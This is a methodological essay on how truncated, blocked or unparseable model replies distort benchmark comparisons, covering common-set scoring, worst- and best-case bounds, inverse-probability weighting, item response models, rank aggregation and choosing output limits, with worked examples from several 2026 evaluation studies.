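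Across the three conditions, accuracy on all problems was 67% to 70%, and 30.5% to 31.4% of answers were cut off. On the 127 problems that the model finished in every condition, accuracy was 97.6% to 100%. With no help, 146 of the model's answers were finished, 146 were correct, and 144 were both. The usual score therefore measured little more than whether the model finished.

Compared with no help, providing the full solution changed the result on 23 of the 210 problems, turning 10 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. At most two of the 23 were in the common set. An evaluator who looked only at that set would find no effect of help, however useful it was on harder problems. The full set showed no significant effect either.

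Truncation can affect a larger share of the data when items are scored in groups. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, some scores require a model to get all six tasks in a group right. Only 2.1% of one model's replies were truncated, but this left 144 of its 1,440 groups (10%) incomplete. Each of those groups also contained a wrong answer, since the model would still have no successful groups if every missing answer were counted as right. Keeping only complete groups would therefore discard 144 known failures. This model would score zero either way, but discarding known failures would raise the score of a model that got some groups right.

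### A model that doesn't finish

A common set contains no unfinished answers, so it can't show that one model finishes less often than another. This matters when a new version of a model improves mainly by finishing more answers.

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on problems in which rules and arguments conflict. During training, answers that ran past 40,960 tokens earned nothing. The researchers then tested the model on 13 other benchmarks. It improved most on three with long answers: GPQA Diamond (science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and BBEH (a broad set of reasoning tasks). For these they also reported the gain on the items that neither version had truncated:

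| Benchmark | Truncated before training | Truncated after | Gain on all items (points) | Gain where neither was truncated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 6.6% | 1.5% | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.5% | 6.6% | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| BBEH | 11.6% | 7.1% | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Only about a third of each gain comes from items that both versions finished. This share is approximate because the full gains are averages over three runs, while the last column comes from one. The rest of each gain comes from items where at least one version hit the token limit, which the trained model did less often. On GPQA Diamond and BBEH, the gains in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

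The larger gain, measured on all items, is the relevant one for someone who has to use the model under the same limit. The smaller gain, measured on the items every model answered, is better evidence about reasoning. But it doesn't measure what the training would have added without a limit, because the excluded items probably needed the longest reasoning, and the training may have helped more or less on those than on the rest.

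Qwen3.5-2B, one of the smaller models in the same study, reached the token limit on 82.6% of the benchmark's 1,440 items with thinking switched on, and only 28.7% of its replies contained an answer section. It solved 1.0% of all items but 3.6% of those with an answer section. A common set that included this model could contain at most about 413 items, and scores on that set would not show that the model usually failed to answer. Deveci and colleagues use the score over all items because giving a valid answer is part of the task.

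### A model that chooses what to answer

A model can also do well on a common set by answering only the items that suit it. Suppose Model A answers all 100 items and Model B answers 40, declining the rest:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items B answers | 28 right | 36 right |
| 60 items B declines | 52 right | 15 right, if it had answered |
| All 100 items | 80% | 51% |

Model B leads by 90% to 70% on the common set, but it would have trailed by 29 points if it had answered every item. The 60 items it declined included most of those it would have got wrong and those on which the other model was strongest, and the common set leaves them all out. The same effect can arise unintentionally when a safety filter, a token limit or a tendency to give vague answers mostly affects items the model would get wrong.

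In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of English and Norwegian, content filters blocked 26 of the 1,400 planned responses, all of them to prompts in Norwegian. To balance the comparison, the researchers could drop a question for a model in all four language conditions if the filter had blocked it in any. This would remove 13 combinations of model and question and leave 337 responses in each condition, but the dropped questions would be the ones that filters treated differently in the two languages. If responses in the two languages also differ most on those questions, the balanced data would understate the difference.

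*Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models liberal or conservative personas and asked them to rate political issues. When a biography described the persona, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of prompts. Most of its other replies discussed the issue without giving a rating, and raising the token limit from 15 to 150 didn't help. Ratings were missing for 47% of conservative personas and 37% of liberal ones. The estimated effect of ideology fell from 1.06 on all usable ratings to 0.90 after matching. The study concluded that matching couldn't correct for the unequal losses and excluded the model from all its biography analyses.

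### When the experiment causes the losses

Unequal losses are harder to deal with when the thing being tested affects answer length. Rashid and Kellis had this problem in an earlier pilot of their mathematics experiment, which had six conditions. The token limit cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the prompt included another problem, and 38.6% when it didn't. When the prompt included the equivalent problem and its solution, accuracy was 63.6% over all answers and 82.9% over complete ones.

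If the added material makes the model write past the token limit on some problems, the common set excludes those problems even though the material affected them. Rashid and Kellis discarded the pilot. The truncation rates in the final experiment were nearly equal, although raising the limit had only reduced truncation from 80% to 50% and then to 31%.

Rashid and Kellis also found a fault that would have gone unnoticed in a common set built from readable answers. They asked another model, GLM-5.2, to compare ten candidate problems step by step and then pick the one that used the same method as a given problem. The output limit cut off 63.3% of its 2,000 replies, but the program still read a choice from them, probably a number mentioned partway through the comparison. In a table of answers, R would be 1 for each of these cells, though the model had not reached a conclusion. They noticed the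 problem from the stop reasons and excluded all results from that condition.

### Testing whether losses are unequal

Researchers sometimes use a chi-square test to check whether some groups are missing more answers than others. The test compares the number of missing answers in each group with the number expected if group made no difference. Chun and Elkins (2026) did this in *The Paradox of Robustness*, which studies whether emotional stories sway models that have to apply fixed rules, such as a minimum credit score for a loan. Each of eight models received 1,080 prompts with an emotional passage and 1,080 with a neutral passage of similar length. Malformed replies and API errors left some answers missing.

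For Mistral-7B, the paper's table of losses gives these counts:

| | Usable | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 1,009 | 71 |
| Neutral | 946 | 134 |

In total 205 replies are missing, so with no difference between the conditions we would expect 102.5 in each, along with 977.5 usable replies. The test statistic is the sum over the four cells of

(observed − expected)² / expected

Each count differs from its expected value by 31.5, so the statistic is 2 × 31.5²/102.5 + 2 × 31.5²/977.5 = 21.4. If only chance were at work, the statistic would exceed 3.84 just 5% of the time, so the losses are clearly unequal. Chun and Elkins report a statistic of 14.8, apparently from a different count with more missing replies (17.8% and 24.6%), but the conclusion is the same.

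Mistral-7B's approval rate was 2.6 percentage points lower with the emotional passages. Chun and Elkins call this result only suggestive because the losses were unequal between conditions. Grok 4.1 Fast also had significantly unequal losses (p = 0.039), in the opposite direction. With six models tested, one p-value that low could easily occur by chance. The test also treats all replies as independent, although each condition consisted of 54 prompts repeated 20 times. If a few prompts caused most of the failures, the p-values are too low.

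A non-significant result is even easier to misread. DeepSeek V3 lost two replies, both in the neutral condition. Two losses can't be split more unevenly, yet the p-value was 0.42, so the test could not have found a difference. Llama-3.3-70B lost 18.5% of its replies, 201 with emotional passages and 199 with neutral ones, and the reported p-value was 0.71. Similar counts don't show that the model failed on the same prompts in both conditions, or that its missing decisions would have resembled the ones it gave.

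A chi-square test on the number of missing answers can miss the error in a common set, because that error depends on the gap between the models' scores. Suppose two models run out of tokens on the same 20 of 100 items. Model A leads by 10 points on the remaining 80, and Model B would have led by 40 points on the missing 20. The models are level overall, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40, but the common set shows a 10-point lead for A. The chi-square statistic is zero because both models have 20 missing answers.

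In *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026), losses were balanced across conditions but still removed most of what the trial set out to study. The trial randomly assigned 1,199 prompts to different amounts of compression to see how shortening a prompt affects the result. Only the first 358 requests succeeded, apparently because the account ran out of credit. Success rates were nearly the same for every amount of compression, so a test for unequal losses would not have detected a problem. But 69.3% of the shortest third of prompts got a response, compared with 18.7% of the middle third and 1.5% (six of 398) of the longest. The results can be used to compare amounts of compression on short prompts, but there are too few results to do the same for long prompts, where compression could save the most.

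## Other ways to treat missing answers: failures, bounds, weights and statistical models

Comparing models on the common set leaves out every item that at least one model failed to answer. An evaluator who wants to keep those items has to decide how to treat the missing answers, and the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing a model for its product wants to know how well each model does under the product's limits. A researcher who studies reasoning wants to know how well each model would do with enough tokens to finish. Others may only want to know which model is better on the items that all of them can answer.

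### A parallel with clinical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar choice. Suppose a trial compares two blood-pressure drugs, and some patients stop taking theirs because of side effects. The researchers can count stopping as a treatment failure, which statisticians call a composite strategy. In a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what those patients' blood pressure would have been if they had carried on. In a principal-stratum strategy, they compare the drugs only among patients who would have kept taking whichever drug they were given. ICH E9(R1), the 2019 international guidance on drug trials, describes all three strategies.

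| Question about the models | Treatment of missing answers | Trial strategy |
|---|---|---|
| How well does each do under this limit? | Count them as failures | Composite |
| How well would each do with enough tokens? | Rerun the items, or estimate the missing scores | Hypothetical |
| Which is better where all can answer? | Use the common set | Principal stratum |

The analogy with drug trials is imperfect. In most trials each patient gets one drug, so nobody can observe which patients would have tolerated both. But an evaluator can give every item to every model and see which items they all answer, although a second run might produce a slightly different list.

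The guidance also separates events such as stopping a drug from data that are merely missing, such as a lost blood sample. Stopping the drug is a result of the trial, while losing the sample is a record-keeping accident. In an evaluation, hitting the output limit is like stopping the drug, and losing an answer because the evaluator's server crashed is like losing the sample. An evaluator can therefore reasonably count truncated answers as failures and still treat crashed requests as unknown.

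### Counting missing answers as failures

The best argument for counting a missing answer as a failure is that the user gets nothing from it. This rule also requires no guess about what the model would have written, and skipping hard items can't raise a model's score. Zhang and colleagues also included truncated attempts when they measured token use and time, so a model that runs out of tokens looks both less accurate and less efficient.

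The choice between excluding invalid replies and counting them as wrong can change which model comes first. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, all now old, six tests of reading charts. The share of replies in the required format ranged from 32% to 83% between models. On CALVI, a test that includes misleading charts, the small model Pix2Struct led when they scored only valid replies, and GPT-4V led when they counted invalid replies as wrong. On another test, GPT-4V trailed people by 6 percentage points when they excluded invalid replies and by 26 when they counted them as wrong.

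The main objection is that the score then depends on the limit the evaluator chose, as it did for Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens. In *CleanScore* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% on school mathematics problems with a limit of 320 tokens, which cut off 29.8% of its replies. With a limit of 768 tokens, it finished every reply and scored 93.0%.

Sometimes an evaluation limits tokens in a way nobody would in practice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* counts the unfinished answers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as unsuccessful, but classes them as failures of delivery rather than errors of reasoning. The researchers collected the answers in stages. Of the 8,640 selected attempts, 3,609 had a limit of 2,048 tokens, 3,393 had a limit of 3,072, and 1,638 had a limit of 6,144. The score therefore describes this procedure, and a company that set any one of those limits for all requests would get a different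 result.

Some scores have no failing value. If an evaluation measures how often a model says "yes", an empty reply is neither a yes nor a no. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, an empty reply could count as a success, since it contains nothing harmful. The evaluator then has to state which value a missing answer gets and why.

### The best and worst a score could be

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume anything about the missing answers can calculate the lowest and highest scores they allow. Suppose an evaluation has n planned items, a model gave usable responses to a of them, and c of those were right. If every missing answer would have been wrong, the score is

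lowest = c / n

and if every missing answer would have been right, it is

highest = (c + n − a) / n

The two bounds differ by (n − a)/n, the share of answers missing. With 5% missing, the score could be anywhere in a range of 5 percentage points.

The lower bound is the full-denominator score. The answered-only score, c/a, falls between the bounds because using it for all planned items assumes that the missing answers would have been right as often as the others. Verma and colleagues call their score on valid replies an upper bound, but it is not the highest possible score. For the model with 32% valid replies, the true bounds are 68 points apart.

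The bounds for GPT-OSS-120B are much closer together. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* tests whether a model can tell when to act on a request, ask a question first or propose relaxing a constraint. Of the 8,640 answers, 7,211 were correct and 185 were truncated. The paper also scores matched pairs and the groups of six, in which every choice has to be right.

| Unit | Planned | Complete | Successes | Missing counted as failures | Complete units only | Best case |
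|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 8,640 | 8,455 | 7,211 | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| Pairs | 4,320 | 4,152 | 3,029 | 70.12% | 72.95% | 73.45% |
| Groups of six | 1,440 | 1,296 | 502 | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

For groups of six, the score on complete groups is higher than the best case, which can't happen with single tasks. Truncation left 144 groups incomplete. In 120 of them, the model had made a wrong choice on another task in the group, so the group failed regardless of the missing answer. The other 24 could still have succeeded. Adding them to the 502 known successes gives a best case of 526 out of 1,440.

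Leaving out all 144 incomplete groups discards those 120 known failures. It also treats the omitted groups as if 38.73% of them, or about 56, would have succeeded, when at most 24 could have. An evaluator who scores items in groups should keep any group that already contains a failure and treat only the other incomplete groups as unknown.

Bounds this narrow can settle some comparisons. On the 4,320 tasks given to both models, GPT-OSS-120B made the right choice between 83.54% and 85.67% of the time. Claude 5 Sonnet, which had no missing answers, did so 87.25% of the time, so it leads even in GPT-OSS-120B's best case. Under a stricter score that also checks the content of the response, GPT-OSS-120B leads even in its worst case, with between 32.52% and 34.65% against Claude 5 Sonnet's 31.11%. However, the models ran under different settings.

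### Bounds on the gap between two models

For a gap between Models A and B, the extreme cases combine the best for one model with the worst for the other:

lowest gap = A's lowest score − B's highest score

highest gap = A's highest score − B's lowest score

The distance between these bounds is A's share of missing answers plus B's. If each model lost 5% of its answers, the gap between their scores could be anywhere in a 10-point range. Counting all missing answers as failures gives a value inside that range. This is the most pessimistic assumption for a single model's score, but in a comparison it favours the model that lost fewer answers.

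Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, tested whether advice helps an AI agent finish a task after one of its tools fails. Each agent ran under matched conditions, once with advice and once with a neutral message. The main cause of missing results was interruptions in the infrastructure, not token limits, but the calculation is the same. For GPT-4.1, Gupta planned 216 pairs of runs. With advice, the agent succeeded in 73 of 198 runs with a known result, which leaves 18 unknown. With the neutral message, it succeeded in 67 of 200, which leaves 16 unknown. The bounds are

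lowest gap = (73 − (67 + 16)) / 216 = −4.6 points

highest gap = ((73 + 18) − 67) / 216 = +11.1 points

The same data give three different single figures, depending on the treatment of the missing results:

| Treatment | Success with advice minus success without |
|---|---|
| Use all known results | 36.9% − 33.5% = +3.4 points |
| Count unknown results as failures | 33.8% − 31.0% = +2.8 points |
| Use the 188 pairs with both results known | +1.1 points |
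| Bounds over all 216 pairs | −4.6 to +11.1 points |

All three single figures favour advice, but the bounds show that the missing results could reverse the conclusion. Gupta's later experiment, which checked whether the agent left the files and issues in the correct state, had only one unknown result. Revised advice produced 161 known successes out of 192, compared with 142 out of 192 with neutral feedback, so the gain was between 9.9 and 10.4 percentage points.

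When many replies are truncated, bounds can be too wide to be useful. *CleanScore* compares a model's scores on public test questions with its scores on fresh versions of them, since a model that has memorised the public ones should do worse on the fresh ones. The token limit cut off 25.3% of OLMo-2-7B's replies. The estimated difference was 1.5 points, but the bounds ran from −24.5 to +25.8, which the paper calls "too wide to settle anything". The range is about 50 points because both scores were missing roughly a quarter of their answers. Keeping only the questions with no truncated version moved the estimate to −0.8 points, and the data did not show which estimate was closer to the true difference.

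Even a small share of missing answers can matter if the effect is also small. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments and tested whether a run of earlier answers in the same conversation influenced the next one. The conversation changed the chance of a "no" by about 5 percentage points on average, or 0.17 standard deviations. But the program couldn't parse 7.09% of the replies, a larger share than the effect itself. Filling them all in to weaken the effect reduced it to 0.025 standard deviations, and filling them in to strengthen it raised it to 0.32. The original 0.17 is almost exactly in the middle of this range, though Temkit calls it the optimistic end. The effect kept its direction in both cases, so the missing replies make its size uncertain but don't account for all of it.

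### Missing answers and sampling error

Bounds show how much the missing answers could change the result on these items, while a confidence interval shows how much the result might change with another sample of items or people. Adding items narrows a confidence interval, but it doesn't narrow the bounds if the same share of answers goes missing.

In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) calculated both. They asked nine models to predict how 430 people had answered survey questions and tested whether the predictions improved with more information about each person. Errors ran from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for the worst possible. In the main analysis, they compared predictions made with two kinds of information, using only the questions where both predictions were valid. They then calculated bounds over all the questions, allowing every missing prediction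 any error from 0 to 1. If only one of the two predictions was missing, they kept the other's known error.

The bounds excluded zero in 256 of 270 comparisons, so the missing answers could have reversed or erased the difference in only 14. To account for sampling error as well, the researchers drew 500 new samples from the 430 people and recalculated the bounds for each. The resulting wider ranges excluded zero in only 102 comparisons, compared with 117 for ordinary confidence intervals, which ignore the missing answers. Allowing for missing answers therefore removed 15 of the 117 apparent findings. Most of the other comparisons were already uncertain because of sampling error.

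Mistral Small, one of the models affected, had an error increase of 0.015 when it received each person's survey history and a summary of their self-description. Depending on what the missing answers would have been, the increase could have been anywhere from 0.008 to 0.019, so the predictions got worse for these 430 people. Including sampling error widened the range to −0.005 to +0.032, and Chidichimo and colleagues no longer drew a firm conclusion about the direction of the change.

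### A check that looks like a worst case

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used a different calculation to check whether truncation had distorted their results. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, gives each prompt to a model 40 times and records how often the reply passes. It also grades truncated replies as pass or fail. For each model and type of task, they multiplied the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between truncated and finished replies. They describe the product as the most that truncation could have changed the score, and they flagged any product of 4 points or more.

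To see what the product measures, let r be the truncation rate, T the pass rate of truncated replies and F the pass rate of finished ones. The score on all replies is

(1 − r) × F + r × T = F + r × (T − F)

The product r × (T − F) is therefore the score on all replies minus the score on finished replies. It measures how much the result would change if the researchers dropped the truncated replies. Letting the model finish those replies could change the result more, and the product doesn't measure that effect.

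In the original set of nine models and four types of task, 35 of the 36 combinations stayed below 4 points. One of those 35 was a small DeepSeek-R1 model on harmful requests. 14.0% of its replies were truncated, and the pass rate for those replies was 12 points lower. Multiplying the two figures gives only 1.7 points, but finishing the truncated replies could have changed up to 14% of the results.

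Among five further models, three of 20 combinations exceeded the threshold. The largest product was 21.8 points, for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on tasks with detailed instructions, where 48.5% of replies were truncated and these passed 45 percentage points less often than finished ones. Finished replies can't pass more than 100% of the time, so at most 55% of the truncated ones passed. If all the truncated replies would have passed when finished, the score would have risen by between 21.8 and 48.5 points. The supposed worst case of 21.8 points is therefore the smallest value that the true worst case could have.

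### Scores by length and weighted averages

To get a single estimate narrower than the bounds, an evaluator has to assume something about the missing answers. A common assumption is that they resemble the observed answers to similar items. If long items go missing more often, the evaluator can divide the items into bands by length and score each band separately. Suppose a model produces these results:

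| Band | Planned | Answered | Right | Score on answered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Long | 100 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The answered-only score is 101/130, or 77.7%, because most of the answered items are short. Half the planned items were short and half were long, so weighting the two bands equally gives 70%. Reporting a score for each band is often more useful than either average, because a reader with mostly long documents can look at the 50% score on long items.

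Inverse-probability weighting is a more general version of the same idea. Each answered item gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the estimated chance that the model answers an item of that kind:

weighted score = (sum of Y / p over the answered items) / n

Here p is 0.9 for short items and 0.4 for long ones. Each answered long item has a weight of 2.5, so it counts for itself and 1.5 missing ones. The score is (81/0.9 + 20/0.4)/200 = 70%, the same as before, so the weights add nothing with only two bands. Weights help when the chance of an answer depends on several recorded variables, such as length, subject and language, and separate bands for every combination would contain too few items. To compare several models, the evaluator can weight the items in the common set by the inverse of the chance that every model answers them.

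The estimate is correct only if the missing answers within each band would have been right as often as the observed ones. This is doubtful when reasoning is truncated. Rashid and Kellis suggest that truncation depends at least as much on the problem's difficulty as on the limit. If the model would have got 90% of the lost short items right but only 30% of the lost long ones, the true score would be 128/200, or 64%. Weighting moves the estimate from 77.7% to 70%, which corrects a little over half of the error.

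The results of GPT-OSS-120B show how an evaluator might use bands in practice. On the tasks it shared with Claude, each of three problem sizes had 1,440 tasks:

| Problem size | Truncated | Missing counted as failures | Answered-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| 8 | 77 | 80.8% | 85.4% |

When missing answers count as failures, the largest problems look hardest. Among the answers it finished, the model did about equally well on all three sizes, so truncation accounts for the whole drop at size 8. Weighting by size makes almost no difference, and the overall score on finished answers is 85.4% with or without it. The lost answers might not have been right at that rate, because the model may have run out of tokens on the hardest problems of each size.

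Weighting also makes the result less precise, because a few answers can dominate the average. A common approximation for the equivalent number of unweighted answers is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with short and long items, this is 200²/361, so the 130 weighted answers are about as precise as 111 unweighted ones. The loss can be far larger, as in the trial of prompt compression, where only six of the 398 longest prompts received a reply. Each of those six would need a weight of about 66.

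Weighting fails when an item can't fit in the context window. Suppose a model answers all 100 short items, gets 80 right, and can't accept any of the 100 long ones. The chance of an answer to a long item is zero, so its weight, 1/0, is undefined, and no answered long item can represent the missing ones. If the evaluator leaves the long items out of the sum and still applies the formula, the result is 80/200, or 40%, the same as counting every long item as a failure. The bounds over all 200 items run from 40% to 90%.

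A statistical program may hide the problem by estimating a small chance instead of zero, or by fitting a smooth curve to the short items and extending it to longer ones. The estimate for long items then comes from the shape of the curve, not from answers to those items. Without such an assumption, the evaluator can report a score for the items that fit within the token limit and either count the rest as failures or leave their scores unknown.

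### Item response models

An item response model estimates the missing scores from the way other models did on the same items. Psychologists developed these models for tests in which people answer different questions. The simplest version, which Wang and colleagues use, gives each model one number for ability, θ, and each item one number for difficulty, β. The chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

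If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower. A program chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable, leaving out the empty cells. A model that answered only easy items then gets less credit for a high score, because other models also did well on those items.

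In the earlier example, Model A got 90% of the short items and 50% of the long ones right, while Model B got 80% of the short items right and couldn't process the long ones. For simplicity, assume that all short items are equally difficult, and that all long items are too. On short items, A's odds of a right answer are 90 to 10, or 9, and B's are 80 to 20, or 4. Under the formula, the ratio between two models' odds is the same on every item, so B's odds are always 4/9 of A's. On long items, A's odds are 1, so B's must be 4/9, or a 31% chance of a right answer. B's estimated score on all 200 items is about 55%, compared with 70% for A.

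The 31% is an estimate for B on long items, which weighting could not produce, but it depends entirely on the assumption that B trails A by the same amount, in odds, on short and long items. Model B may be particularly bad or unusually good with long documents, and its answers to short items can't show which. The estimate also describes how B would do if the documents fitted, not what a user with long documents would get from it.

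More complex statistical models relax some of these assumptions. A two-parameter model lets items differ in how sharply they separate strong language models from weak ones, a three-parameter model also allows for lucky guesses, and others give each language model several abilities. Wang and colleagues compared these with the one-parameter model by hiding about 10% of the cells in their table and predicting the hidden pass rates. The one-parameter model predicted best on three of the four types of task, and the three-parameter model predicted best on the fourth, refusing harmful requests. With only nine reference models, the more complex statistical models seemed to fit chance patterns in the visible cells.

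The one-parameter model's typical error on a hidden pass rate was between 22 and 26 percentage points. Random variation over 40 trials accounts for at most about 8 points of that. Errors in single cells partly cancel in an average over many items, unless they all go in the same direction. The test is also weak evidence about truncation, because the hidden cells were chosen at random, while a token limit tends to remove the answers to hard items.

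Very large tables need faster methods. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) fits a two-parameter statistical model to the results of 2,211 language models on up to 12,032 items. At each step, the program fills every empty cell with its current prediction, so only the observed answers move the estimates from their current values. In simulations with different patterns and rates of missing answers, the estimates were about as accurate as those of competing methods or better, and the program ran up to 200 times faster.

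The simulated answers presumably came from the same kind of formula that the program fitted, so the results show that the program can recover the right values when the formula is true, but not that the formula is right for answers lost to a token limit. If a model runs out of tokens mainly on items that are unusually hard for that model, its observed answers make it look more able than it is, however good the program is. An evaluator can test for this by hiding some answers to the longest items, instead of random ones, and checking whether the predictions are too high.

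### Rankings from incomplete tables

An evaluator who only needs to rank models can combine rankings instead of scores. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method for benchmarks in which some systems have no result on a whole task, for example because running them costs too much or the data are private. Researchers had usually handled such gaps by discarding data or ignoring tasks.

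The method uses every complete ranking that agrees with the available results. Suppose A beat B on a task and nobody tested C. The possible rankings are C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C. The method treats all three as equally likely, so C beats A in one of the three and B in two. A system's score is the sum, over its rivals, of the share of rankings in which it beats each one. This is a form of the Borda count, which is used in some elections. A scores 1 + 2/3 = 1.67, C scores 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and B scores 0 + 1/3 = 0.33. Listing all the rankings would be impossible with many systems, but Himmi and colleagues found formulas that give the shares directly.

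A system with no result therefore gets an average place on that task, however it did elsewhere. Suppose C beats both A and B on task 1 and has no result on tasks 2 and 3, where A beats B:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

A finishes ahead of C, although C beat A on the only task they both completed. The method instead favors a weak system, which gets an average place on tasks where it would have come last. An average place may be a tolerable guess if nobody ran the system because it cost too much. But if the system ran out of tokens, the missing result is evidence that it would have done badly under that limit, and the method doesn't use that evidence.

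Rankings also ignore the size of a lead, so winning a task by 1 point counts as much as winning it by 30. But they let the evaluator combine tasks with different scales, such as accuracy and speed, without converting them to a common one. The method can also rank systems on each item, but right-or-wrong scoring leaves most systems tied, so a strict ranking needs a rule for breaking ties.

Some more recent work on incomplete tables uses item response models, which estimate a missing result from the system's other answers instead of giving it an average place. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Habba and others that holds the estimates for a shared set of items fixed as reference points, so researchers can add models and datasets without refitting the whole table.

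## Preventing the losses and reporting those that remain

Every method of handling missing answers either reduces precision or relies on an assumption, so it is better to lose fewer answers. The number lost depends on how the evaluator fits long inputs to the models, sets the output limit and handles interrupted requests.

### Fitting long inputs to the models

If some documents are too long for some models, the evaluator can leave those documents out, cut every document to the same length for all models, or give each model as much text as it can take.

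Mai and Attia (2025) excluded inputs longer than 128,000 tokens from *HELM Long Context* so that every input would fit every model. This Stanford leaderboard compares 11 models, with context windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, on five tasks of 100 items each. For the tasks about novels and long conversations, they discarded the items that were over the limit. For two question-answering tasks, software built each input by adding irrelevant passages up to a chosen length, so no question had to be excluded.

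They counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, so their ceiling is about 128,000 words. At 0.75 words per token, that is about 171,000 tokens, which still fits in a 300,000-token window. An evaluator who used the same ceiling for models with 128,000-token windows would lose many items.

When models differ only in their context windows, choosing items below a length ceiling produces much the same set as keeping the items every model answered. However, the evaluator can fix the set in advance and replace discarded items with shorter ones, and adding a model removes no items unless its window is below the ceiling. The scores apply only to inputs below the ceiling. The two Llama 4 models got no advantage here from their 10-million-token windows and came fifth and eighth.

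Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, instead gave every model the same amount of text. They asked models to forecast a war in the Middle East from news reports published up to each of 11 successive moments. At each moment, they listed the newest articles first, with up to 2,000 characters from each, and stopped at 480,000 characters (about 120,000 tokens). They added a marker giving the number of older articles left out.

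About 230 full-length articles fit into that budget. The pool had 158 articles at the first moment, so all of them fit, but it had 1,787 at the last, so most of the older ones probably had to be left out. The comparison between models is fair at each moment because they all received the same text. Comparisons between moments are harder to interpret because the later forecasts draw on a smaller share of the available news.

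Li and colleagues set the budget in characters. A token budget would have allowed more text for models whose tokenizers put more characters in each token.

Letting each model use its own maximum token limit is closest to what a customer would do, but part of the gap between two models' scores may then come from the different lengths of their context windows, as it did for GPT-4 and Vicuña-13B on medical records.

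| Design | Same for every model | Left unequal or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only items that fit every model | Items and their full text | Performance on longer items |
| Same text budget | Items and the text shown | Tokens used for that text; the benefit of a longer window |
| Each model's own maximum | Items and the rule for cutting them | Amount of text each model reads |

### Choosing an output limit

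To choose an output limit, an evaluator can run a pilot on a sample of items, using every model and the highest limit the providers allow, and record the length of each reply. The share of replies longer than a given lower limit estimates the truncation rate at that limit, so one pilot is enough to compare all the lower limits.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tried three token limits on 24 questions before rerunning a 406-question test on Indian financial regulation. The average truncation rate across models was 1.1% at 512 tokens, 0.4% at 1,024 and zero at 2,048. If all 11 models in the rerun were also in the pilot, these rates mean three, one and no truncated replies out of 264 at each limit. Pall chose 512 tokens because a higher limit seemed to help so little.

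The pilot predicted the average well, since 1.3% of replies reached the limit in the full run. But the losses were concentrated in two models. Kimi K2 lost 5.9% of its replies and GPT-OSS 20B lost 5.2%, while no other model lost more than 1.7%. An evaluator should therefore look at each model separately and set the limit high enough for the one with the longest replies.

Twenty-four questions are also too few to do this reliably. A model that loses 5.9% of its replies has a 23% chance (0.941^24) of losing none in a pilot of that size. As a rule of thumb, if none of n replies reaches the limit, the true rate could be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. That is about 12% for 24 replies, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 replies per model.

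A generous limit costs little for a model that stops early, because the evaluator pays for the tokens it generates and not for the ones it could have generated. Suppose 950 of 1,000 replies need 400 tokens, 45 need 3,000, and 5 repeat themselves until the limit stops them:

| Output limit | Tokens generated | Replies finished |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 405,600 | 950 |
| 4,096 | 535,480 | 995 |

Raising the limit eightfold uses 32% more tokens and prevents the loss of 45 answers. The five repeating replies are the reason to have a limit, since each of them uses eight times as many tokens as before.

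*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on diagnosing diseases from microscope images of tissue. Models that don't reason before answering could generate up to 1,024 tokens. One small medical model, MedGemma-1.5-4B, reached that limit in 17.6% of its responses, often by repeating itself. The rest of these models reached it in only 36 of 288,260 responses, so for nearly all of their responses, a higher limit would have made no difference to the score or the cost.

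### Forcing an answer

For models that reason before answering, *CaseScope* set a limit of 4,096 tokens and made any model still reasoning at that point give an answer. The software added a sentence to the unfinished reasoning to say that time was short and the solution had to come now, and then added the marker that ends the reasoning. The model had up to 512 more tokens to answer from its reasoning so far.

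This happened in 14,623 responses from eight models. It affected 34.7% of the responses from Qwen3.5-9B and 23.0% of those from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but at most 5.7% for any other model. Only one response was still unfinished afterwards, and it counted as no answer.

Forcing a model to answer at the token limit fills almost every empty cell, but it changes what the score measures. The score now measures how good the model's answer is when it has to stop at 4,096 tokens, rather than how often it reaches an answer within that limit or what it would have answered with more tokens. This is useful to know only if the real product would also stop the model there. A forced answer may also be a guess, which has a 50% chance of being right on the benchmark's true-or-false statements.

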